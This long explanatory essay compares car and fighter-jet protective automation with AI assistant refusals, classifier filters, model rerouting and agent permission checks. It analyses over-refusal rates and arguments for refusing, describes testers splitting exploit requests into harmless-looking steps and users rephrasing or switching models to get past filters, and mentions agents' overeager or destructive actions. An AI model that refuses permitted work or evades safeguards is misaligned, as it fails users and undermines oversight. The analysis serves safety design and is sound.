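McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018), in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 1,212 owners of 2016 and 2017 cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. About 500 people answered questions on each system. In 2017, when they responded, AEB was new to 89% of those who answered questions about it, so the results describe early impressions better than current opinion. Only about 13% of those invited took part, and their average age was 57.

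| System | Trust it | Find it useful | Have switched it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind-spot monitor | 84% | 94% | 4% |
| Lane departure warning | 77% | 77% | 40% |
| Forward collision warning | 69% | 85% | 11% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 66% | 85% | 11% |

Owners trusted lane departure warning more than automatic emergency braking (AEB), but they were nearly four times as likely to have switched it off. The most common reason for switching off either system was annoyance. Owners can believe that a lane warning works correctly and still find it annoying, so a manufacturer that measured only trust would have expected more owners to switch off AEB.

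McDonald and colleagues reported that 63% of owners with AEB said it had braked to avoid a collision. The published counts show only 167 people (33%) answering yes, but these counts are probably in the wrong rows, because they match all three published percentages if 320 people said yes, 167 said no and 17 were unsure.

Even so, 63% is surprisingly high for cars that were at most about two years old. Some owners may have confused braking with a warning. When asked about forward collision warning, 29% wrongly thought it brakes by itself.

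The survey had no question about whether the braking was necessary, so it can't show how many owners had experienced phantom braking or how it affected their trust. The closest result is that 16% had at some point been confused by what AEB did. Their confusion could have come from unnecessary braking, but also from necessary braking they didn't understand. It would be more useful to ask drivers to describe their last activation, say whether they thought it was necessary, and rate their trust separately.

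### Whether protection encourages risk

Several test pilots worried that the chevrons would encourage pilots to fly lower. The chevrons warn a pilot that a recovery is near, but they also show how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. Three of the 15 pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. With so few pilots, the true share who would change their flying could be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

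Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Supporters of leaving them on argued that a pilot who sees the chevrons can pull up before the automation has to.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in the first year of service that the chevrons could change how squadron pilots flew. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots were using them in strafing, in which the aircraft dives towards a ground target and fires its gun. The chevrons could make strafing safer by reminding a pilot who is concentrating on the target to pull up, but they could also tempt the pilot to keep firing for longer. In the 30-degree dive used in earlier examples, the aircraft loses 100 m of height with each extra second, and a pilot who waits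 until the chevrons almost meet depends on the map and the navigation system being right.

Pilots changed how they used the display, but this doesn't show that they took more risk. Koltai and colleagues suggest a simulator experiment in which some pilots have chevrons and others don't, to see whether one group flies lower than before. The Air Force could also compare the lowest heights on recorded training flights before and after it installed the system.

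A simple calculation shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. If a system prevents a share s of collisions, and operators get into danger k times as often because they have it, the number of collisions changes by a factor of:

k × (1 − s)

The system stops helping when k reaches 1/(1 − s). In the earlier example, in which Auto GCAS prevents 83 of 100 collisions, pilots would have to get into danger nearly six times as often to cancel the benefit. With AEB that prevents half of crashes into the car ahead, drivers would have to double their risk. A smaller change in behaviour would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

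Drivers show little sign of so large a change. McDonald and colleagues found that 94% of owners said AEB had not affected their following distance, while 5% said they followed more closely. If that 5% had doubled their risk and everyone else had stayed the same, AEB would prevent 47.5% of these crashes instead of 50%. Drivers may not notice or admit that they follow more closely, so crash data are better evidence. The reductions that Cicchino and PARTS found came from people driving their own cars, so they already include the effects of any extra risk those people took.

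Overreliance seems more likely with systems that people use all the time. In the AAA Foundation survey, 30% of owners with a blind-spot monitor said they at least sometimes relied on it without looking for themselves. Only about 7% of owners with AEB said it made them at least sometimes comfortable looking away from the road, phoning or texting. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed continuously. In the last two weeks, the 29 drivers were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, although the pattern differed between groups.

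A driver who uses Pilot Assist sees it work for hours and can gradually learn to pay less attention. AEB rarely acts, so drivers have few chances to learn this. Auto GCAS also rarely acts, but its chevrons can give a pilot feedback whenever the aircraft flies near the ground. Designers should therefore watch for overreliance on the display as well as on the recovery.

Some drivers also overestimate AEB. When McDonald and colleagues asked about its limitations, 8% chose the answer that it can be relied on to prevent all rear-end collisions. Those drivers could be less careful in conditions where AEB is weak, such as at night or with a dirty sensor, even if they don't follow any closer in normal traffic.

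### Recovering trust after an unneeded intervention

An unneeded intervention does not have to reduce trust permanently. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two simulator experiments that measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive. Trust rose during the first interactions, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the drive continued. It also fell temporarily when the car asked the driver to take over.

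People can forgive a mistake more easily in a simulator, however, because nobody can get hurt. The automation in the experiments also drove continuously, so participants soon saw it working properly again. After phantom braking, a driver may go months before AEB brakes for a real hazard. Uneventful driving can show that false braking is rare, but not that the system would work in an emergency.

Auto GCAS provides some evidence from real use. Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that, according to pilots, activations had not harmed the system's reputation. Pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems. Lyons likewise says that technical information and pilots' beliefs about the cause of an error were important in the first year. A pilot who attributes a fault to a particular part can keep trusting the rest of the system, provided the explanation is correct and someone fixes the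 part.

Pilots became more concerned about a new kind of nuisance in the second year, but trust still rose in the third. Lyons says that pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system, and that engineers were preparing a fix. This fits LeClair and colleagues' argument that predictable nuisance activations do less damage than unexplained errors. But the rescue videos were spreading at the same time, so we can't tell how much the explanation or the promised fix contributed to the rise in trust.

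Explaining an intervention immediately is hard. When a car brakes for a harmless object, its software has classified that object as a threat. The car can display what it detected, such as a stationary vehicle ahead, but not that the braking was unnecessary, because someone usually has to review the recording to determine that. A useful explanation might therefore start with a short message at the time, followed by a later one explaining what went wrong and whether an update will fix it.

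If a manufacturer knows that a certain bridge or car park ramp causes false braking, warning owners before they reach it could help. An apology is less useful to drivers because it doesn't help them predict the next activation. It might still reassure them that the manufacturer takes the problem seriously, but I expect it to work badly if the same car brakes for the same bridge a week later.

A manufacturer could test these remedies by giving an explanation to a random half of the drivers who experience an unneeded stop. If 5% of that half switched AEB off within a month, compared with 10% of the other half, the manufacturer would need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large carmaker could find that many quickly. With 495 pilots, a tenth of whom have an activation each year, the Air Force would need about 17 years to reach that number.

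### What to track after release

The most direct measure of acceptance is the share of operating hours with the system switched on. Designers should also record why it was off. If a squadron orders its pilots to fly without Auto GCAS, usage will be low even if every pilot trusts the system.

Overrides by operators show what they do during an intervention. Cancelling an unneeded recovery is sensible, so reviewers should count needed and unneeded activations separately. A rise in the share of needed recoveries that pilots cancel would be a serious warning sign. A low share is less informative, because an unconscious pilot can't cancel a recovery and some recoveries end before anyone can react.

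Complaints are easier to interpret as a rate per activation. Suppose a fleet has 100 activations and 20 complaints in one year, then 300 activations and 30 complaints in the next. Complaints rise by half, but the rate falls from 20% to 10%. Operators may have become more tolerant, or they may have decided that complaining is pointless. If more of them are also switching the system off, the second explanation is more likely.

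To learn how an activation affects trust, researchers need to question the same people before and after their first activation, and compare them with similar people who haven't had one. Suppose average trust rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among pilots who have an activation, and from 5.0 to 5.5 among those who don't. The activation then accounts for only about 0.1 of the increase. Without the comparison, researchers would also attribute to the activation the effects of everything else that happened that year, including any rescue videos.

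With about 50 first activations a year, the Air Force could detect an average change of roughly 0.4 points, if individual changes have a standard deviation of one point. It would have to question all 495 pilots in advance, because nobody knows who will have an activation. For a new system, the silent release is a good time to question operators, since they have not yet felt it intervene.

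## Setting refusals in AI assistants

An AI assistant's refusal is a protective override that works by withholding help. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the assistant should have answered.

A wrong refusal is usually less serious than phantom braking, because it wastes some of the user's time but otherwise leaves their situation unchanged. It can still matter a great deal to an engineer trying to stop a cyberattack.

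### Where refusals come from

Developers train the assistant itself to refuse some requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen the user's input, the assistant's output or both. A classifier can block a request that the assistant would have answered, and users often can't tell which of the two stopped them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A trained classifier then examines the escalated traffic, and its output and the probe's together determine what gets blocked.

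Two imperfect stages can make a fairly precise filter. Suppose the probe escalates 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to the classifier, which then blocks 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 95% of all harmful requests and 0.1% of all harmless ones.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter filters. Anthropic expects the filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it counts a block as a false positive only if the filter was not meant to block that kind of use. For example, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. When the filter blocks a researcher who has a good reason to examine a compiled program, it is working as designed, so the block is equivalent to a nuisance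 activation and would not be counted as a false positive.

### Most refusals reach legitimate users

Suppose users send an assistant a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter stops 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. About 91% of the requests it refuses are then harmless.

Alarms and automatic braking have the same base-rate problem. Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes the share of refusals that are wrong, which would still be 91% if the filter caught all 100. Refusing a tenth as many harmless requests would lower that share to 51%.

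The filter wrongly refuses about 10.5 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth having if answering a harmful request does, on average, more than 10.5 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. That is doubtful for tasteless jokes but much more plausible for instructions on making a biological weapon, even if very few of the people who ask could carry them out.

### Measuring over-refusal with test sets

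*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, is an early test suite for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. A crude filter might refuse a safe prompt such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The unsafe prompts are necessary because an assistant that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. OR-Bench, a later benchmark by Cui and colleagues, has a similar control of 600 toxic prompts in ten categories, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

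*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) still uses XSTest, on which a model trained to give a fixed refusal turned down 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. The researchers counted a polite explanation that redirected the user as a refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which introduces a newer set of 580 prompts, has a separate category for partial refusals. The same assistant could therefore score differently under the two methods.

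XSTest is also too small to measure the low refusal rates that matter now. It has 250 safe prompts, so an assistant that wrongly refuses 0.1% of sensitive-sounding requests would refuse, on average, one prompt every four runs. An assistant that refuses none of the 250 could still have a true refusal rate as high as 1.2%.

Developers now publish their own results in system cards released with new models. Anthropic tests each model on harmless and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs the tests with and without the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) used on Claude.ai, its consumer service.

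| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt makes every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives a million requests, including 100 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones on sensitive topics. The system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause 34 wrong refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. This mix of requests is invented, but the tradeoff looks reasonable for serious harms.

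OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely its models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra does better on both than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. Because OpenAI measures helpfulness, the results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates.

### Why real traffic can give a different answer

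*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. This measure differs from the rates in the table because it covers all kinds of requests and includes correct refusals.

The two kinds of measurement disagree partly because they may test different systems. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without its classifiers. Fable 5 alone refused 0.01% of harmless requests, but the classifiers could also block users' requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In tests by another company, Artificial Analysis, the classifiers sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Neither company's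 questions are typical of what people ask, but the 0.01% figure alone would have badly misled a biologist about how often to expect a refusal.

Classifiers can also make more mistakes on harder questions. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

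*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a still more specialised case, in which models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins. Opus 4.8 declined 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the toxin stand-ins. Because the task was to detect dangerous sequences, even refusing to assess the toxin stand-ins withheld protective help. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on the harmless sequences was over 60 times its rate in Anthropic's general test.

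An average over all traffic can hide such a group completely. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind and the assistant refuses 37% of them, they add 37 refusals per million requests. The average for the replayed Cessna flights hid the student pilots in the same way.

Some tests overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its production benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A developer could halve the error rate on such a test without most users noticing.

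With real traffic, nobody knows which refusals were right until someone reviews them. For defensive coding, Anthropic sampled real sessions, used a language model to pick out those that were purely defensive, and measured how many its filters would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This method is probably the best, because it combines real requests with a judgement about each one. But the language model can misclassify sessions, and the sample leaves out people who have given up asking.

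### Starting strict and loosening later

Before Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic told reporters that the model's filters would be "deliberately more conservative" at first and would affect some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It kept the blocks on work with dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

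The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard, as expected from the base rate. Running the filter silently at first, without blocking anything, could have found many of these before they annoyed anyone, but the model would then have answered the harmful requests too. A short trial of that kind gives up very little protection in light aircraft, but a single bad answer from a model that might help someone make a weapon could do serious harm, so starting strict is easier to defend for such a model.

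The drawback is that the most interested users often try a new model in its first weeks, when the filters are at their worst. A developer can reduce the damage by running the new filter silently alongside the old one, on a less capable model that is already public.

### Safe completions

A refusal usually depends on what the assistant infers about the user's intentions, which can make it sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

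Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the content of the answer and drops the yes-or-no decision on the request. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the next stage, graders give each answer a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

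r = h × s

An assistant can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining its refusal and suggesting something useful. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works for a risky request.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
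| The same, with some risky detail | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The model does best when it helps as much as it can without losing much safety. OpenAI also changed the policy that the graders apply. An answer is now unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. The model should still refuse users who state that they intend harm, even if the information is general.

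Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
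| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

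The results come from the company that developed the method, but the human comparison of the controlled pair is fairly convincing. The automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence. On malicious prompts, safe completions gained more than one point on a four-point scale, but on that scale a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety education adds a point. A model trained to add safety education will score higher even if nobody wanted it.

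*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes that AI assistants continue to refuse the same requests, but that their refusals be steered towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Partial help and partial braking

A safe completion is like the gentle braking a car applies before a collision is certain. Both reduce the harm if the danger is real and barely inconvenience the operator if it isn't. Both are most useful in uncertain cases, which for an assistant are requests whose answers could be used legitimately or harmfully.

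Partial help is harder to limit, however. A car's computer can command 3 m/s² and get roughly that, but an assistant may write more than its designers intended. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request and then gave closely related details. In one test, it declined to give the dose for an injection, then described how to make the injection safer. It is debatable whether that is a failure, since such advice can protect people who will inject anyway. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such answers as harmful.

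A designer who judges one answer at a time can also miss what a series of partial answers makes possible. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, though a weaker model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1.

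### How users react to refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different refusals. Its 480 participants, recruited online in the United States, each rated eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840. Every participant used four chatbots, covering offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot one question for an innocent reason and another for a malicious one, both supplied by the researchers. For example, one participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a book, and another might want jokes to use against a group.

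The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, in five styles:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that pointed to a related topic
- partial compliance, a general answer without actionable detail
- full compliance

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. They liked full compliance best. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal, with explanations rated slightly higher than redirections, especially on transparency.

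The ratings depended mostly on whether the answer matched what participants expected, and hardly at all on the motive they had been given. Pilots and drivers similarly report that an intervention annoys them less if they could have predicted it.

Most of the questions sounded harmless, and participants were role-playing. Someone whose work depends on the answer might be much angrier about a refusal or much less satisfied with a vague reply.

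The most popular kind of refusal is partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that contains no statement of refusal. Users may not realise that something is missing and may rely on the answer as if it were complete, which would be overtrust caused by the design. The study couldn't detect this problem because participants never had to use the answers. OpenAI's safe completions need not have the same problem. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 began by stating which details it would not give, then offered a checklist and a template.

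Developers may find it difficult to train assistants to comply partially. Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models, which seldom used partial compliance. They also tested six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last among the kinds of refusal. A developer who relied on such scores could train an assistant to give the refusals that users like least.

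### What refused users do next

A user can't switch off an AI assistant's filter, but can rephrase the request, give up or try another assistant. Users' stated willingness to use a chatbot again can be a poor guide to their behaviour, as stated intentions were for speed warnings in cars.

Rephrasing a request can get around a refusal, since o3 answered one wording of the pyrotechnics question and refused another. Changing models can also work, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and a DeepSeek model refused none of the sequences in the *BioFirewall* tests. These examples don't show how many people use either method.

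A refusal prevents harm only if the user doesn't get the same help elsewhere. If a filter stops 95 of 100 harmful requests but 60 of the refused users succeed with another wording or another model, it has kept 35 users from getting that help. Legitimate users who find a way around the filter lose only some time, but those who leave for an assistant with weaker filters are no longer protected by the stricter one.

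Developers could measure this from their own records. Suppose a company gives a fuller explanation to a random half of the users it refuses, and 8% of them leave within a week, compared with 10% of the others. The company would need about 3,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the refusal rate in the earlier example, six million requests would produce enough refusals. Refusals are far easier to study than Auto GCAS activations because they are much more common.

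### A request has no last moment

Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because physics determines the last moment at which a recovery will work. A conversation has no such moment, and any harm usually happens later and somewhere else, where the assistant will not see it.

Designers can still apply the lesson about intervening late if they judge how close the danger is by the level of detail instead of the time remaining. An assistant that refuses at the first mention of a virus is like a system that pulls an aircraft up as soon as a mountain comes into view. One that explains how the virus spreads but withholds laboratory procedures intervenes much closer to the danger. OpenAI tries to find that point by asking whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm.

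Like a collision warning system, an assistant can also gain information by waiting. It can ask what the user is working on, which takes little effort. The answer is less reliable than a radar reading because the user can lie, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Asking is therefore most useful where a false answer would do limited damage.

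A nuisance budget measured in seconds does not apply to AI assistants. Designers must decide how much detail an assistant can give in each field, and they have no equivalent of the pull-up tests for finding where legitimate users lose patience.

### The user may be the source of the danger

Pilots almost always want to avoid the crashes that Auto GCAS is designed to prevent. An AI assistant's filter exists partly because some users want the harm to happen, so its designers can't let everyone override it. A filter with a control like the paddle switch would protect against honest users' mistakes but wouldn't stop users who intend harm.

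Designers can instead give more authority to people whose purpose they have checked. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. This resembles NHTSA's exception for police vehicles. Conversely, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Both methods restrict some innocent people, such as an independent researcher without an institution or a user whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake.

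Malicious users, unlike terrain, also look for weaknesses. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests in a test may catch far fewer once people learn which wordings get through. Designers therefore have to keep testing it against people who are trying to defeat it. Replaying ordinary traffic remains a good way to count wrong refusals, but it is a poor test of how the filter handles determined attackers.

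Honest users also have less reason to value a misuse filter than pilots have to value Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS may one day save a pilot's life, and pilots can watch videos of its rescues. A misuse filter's only direct effect on honest users is to obstruct them, and they can't see the attacks it prevents. Keeping wrong refusals rare therefore matters even more for acceptance than keeping wrong interventions rare does in a cockpit.

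### Other people may bear the harm

A pilot who switches off Auto GCAS takes most of the risk, but the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon have no say in how an AI assistant treats the attacker. Refusals are therefore more like automatic braking, which also protects pedestrians.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to when an assistant should refuse. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a malicious purpose. Designers should base the decision to refuse on the severity of the harm to others, then use satisfaction to choose between equally safe ways of refusing.

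Over-refusal can hurt other people as well. If an assistant won't help a hospital's engineer fix a vulnerability, the patients share the risk. The Auto GCAS engineers ranked avoiding interference above protection. That ranking makes sense for most everyday requests, where the harm is small. For the few requests that could contribute to mass deaths, protection should come first, and designers should accept more wrong refusals.

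### An explanation may help the wrong person

The chevrons in an F-16 show the pilot exactly how close the recovery is. If an assistant were equally precise about why it refused, an attacker could change the offending detail and try again. Anthropic allows for such retries in its own tests. The automated attacker can make 400 calls, learns when the filter has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach.

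An assistant should not withhold all explanation when it refuses, because legitimate users, who are the majority, could not predict the next refusal. It can name the rule without revealing how the filter detects a violation. An honest programmer who reads "I can search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs" knows what to do next. The message gives an attacker little, since Anthropic publishes that rule anyway. Listing the words or steps that triggered the filter would help an attacker much more than the programmer.

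## When an AI assistant acts against the user's wishes

Besides refusing requests, some AI systems pass the user's message to a different model, block a command, end the conversation, or tell somebody else what the user is doing. Each of these actions is a greater imposition on the user than the one before, so each needs stronger evidence that harm is likely.

### Switching the model

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a problem before answering. It would do this regardless of which model the user had selected.

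By the end of that September, ChatGPT was switching models more widely. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it might switch when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to one message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder noted that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) describes paying subscribers' complaints that ChatGPT overrode their choice and switched models without telling them. Adults also felt that OpenAI was treating them like children, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*. Users could not turn the switching off, dev.ua reported.

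OpenAI later added a note under rerouted replies saying "Used GPT-5", which a user quotes in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025). Users could then see that the model had been switched, but they still had no choice. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model cut responses that fell short of the company's standards for users in distress by 65–80%. Improving the default model is probably a better remedy than routing, because a model that already answers well doesn't need replacing mid-conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model whose users had objected to the switching, from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

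None of these figures shows how often the router switched a conversation that didn't need it.

### Switching to a weaker model on purpose

OpenAI switches conversations about distress to a model it thinks will serve the user better. In cybersecurity, developers switch to a less capable model to give attackers less help.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and began sending requests that a classifier flagged to the older, weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model was dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, but applied them as a precaution. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from developers, including one whom the classifier flagged while they were reorganising user-interface code. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2. Some early users apparently weren't told that their requests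 had been rerouted, since a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a plan to add notifications later.

By August, some developers had reported that a flag from one session carried over to unrelated ones. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, adds that the identity check meant to restore access was at times blocked for the same accounts. These are individual complaints, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But an appeal route that fails for wrongly flagged users is a serious fault even if few users are affected.

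OpenAI's newer design holds the response while it runs an extra check, and tells the user why the response is delayed. The user can wait or retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. However, after enough flagged requests, the checks can temporarily slow all of the account's requests to certain models, including those unrelated to security. Giving a response a thumbs-down doesn't immediately lift the checks.

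When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately weakened the model's help with building frontier language models without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and within about a day it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

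In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it hid the safeguard because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be more robust. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it catches fewer innocent requests. That is a real advantage, but hiding the safeguard damages trust far more than the 0.03% suggests. In a million requests, about 300 would get a weakened answer, and no user could tell whether a poor answer had been weakened or was an ordinary mistake. The Lion Air pilots had a similar problem with MCAS, which nobody had told them about.

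Users of Anthropic's later models see a notice whenever the conversation switches to a weaker model, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. They can also choose to have the conversation pause when the classifier flags a message, then edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*). If they leave automatic switching on, the conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back.

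The classifiers also check files, search results and connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. A useful notice would identify the file or page responsible, at least when that wouldn't help an attacker.

### Permission prompts that people stop reading

An AI agent is an assistant that can run commands, edit files and use other software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default to approve each command or file change. This gave users full authority, but they simply approved most requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

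Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt. They also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

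The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so an engineer looking after a live database would probably do better. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they seem to read requests that are less frequent and more informative.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, whereas researchers found front crash prevention switched off in 7% of cars. The checks interrupt people with prompts dozens of times a day, so this is roughly what we would expect from the evidence on lane warnings.

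### Blocking only the risky actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default for several plans that August. It sorts actions in three steps:

1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them.
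3. It sends everything else to a classifier, which looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. But without the explanations, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

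Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

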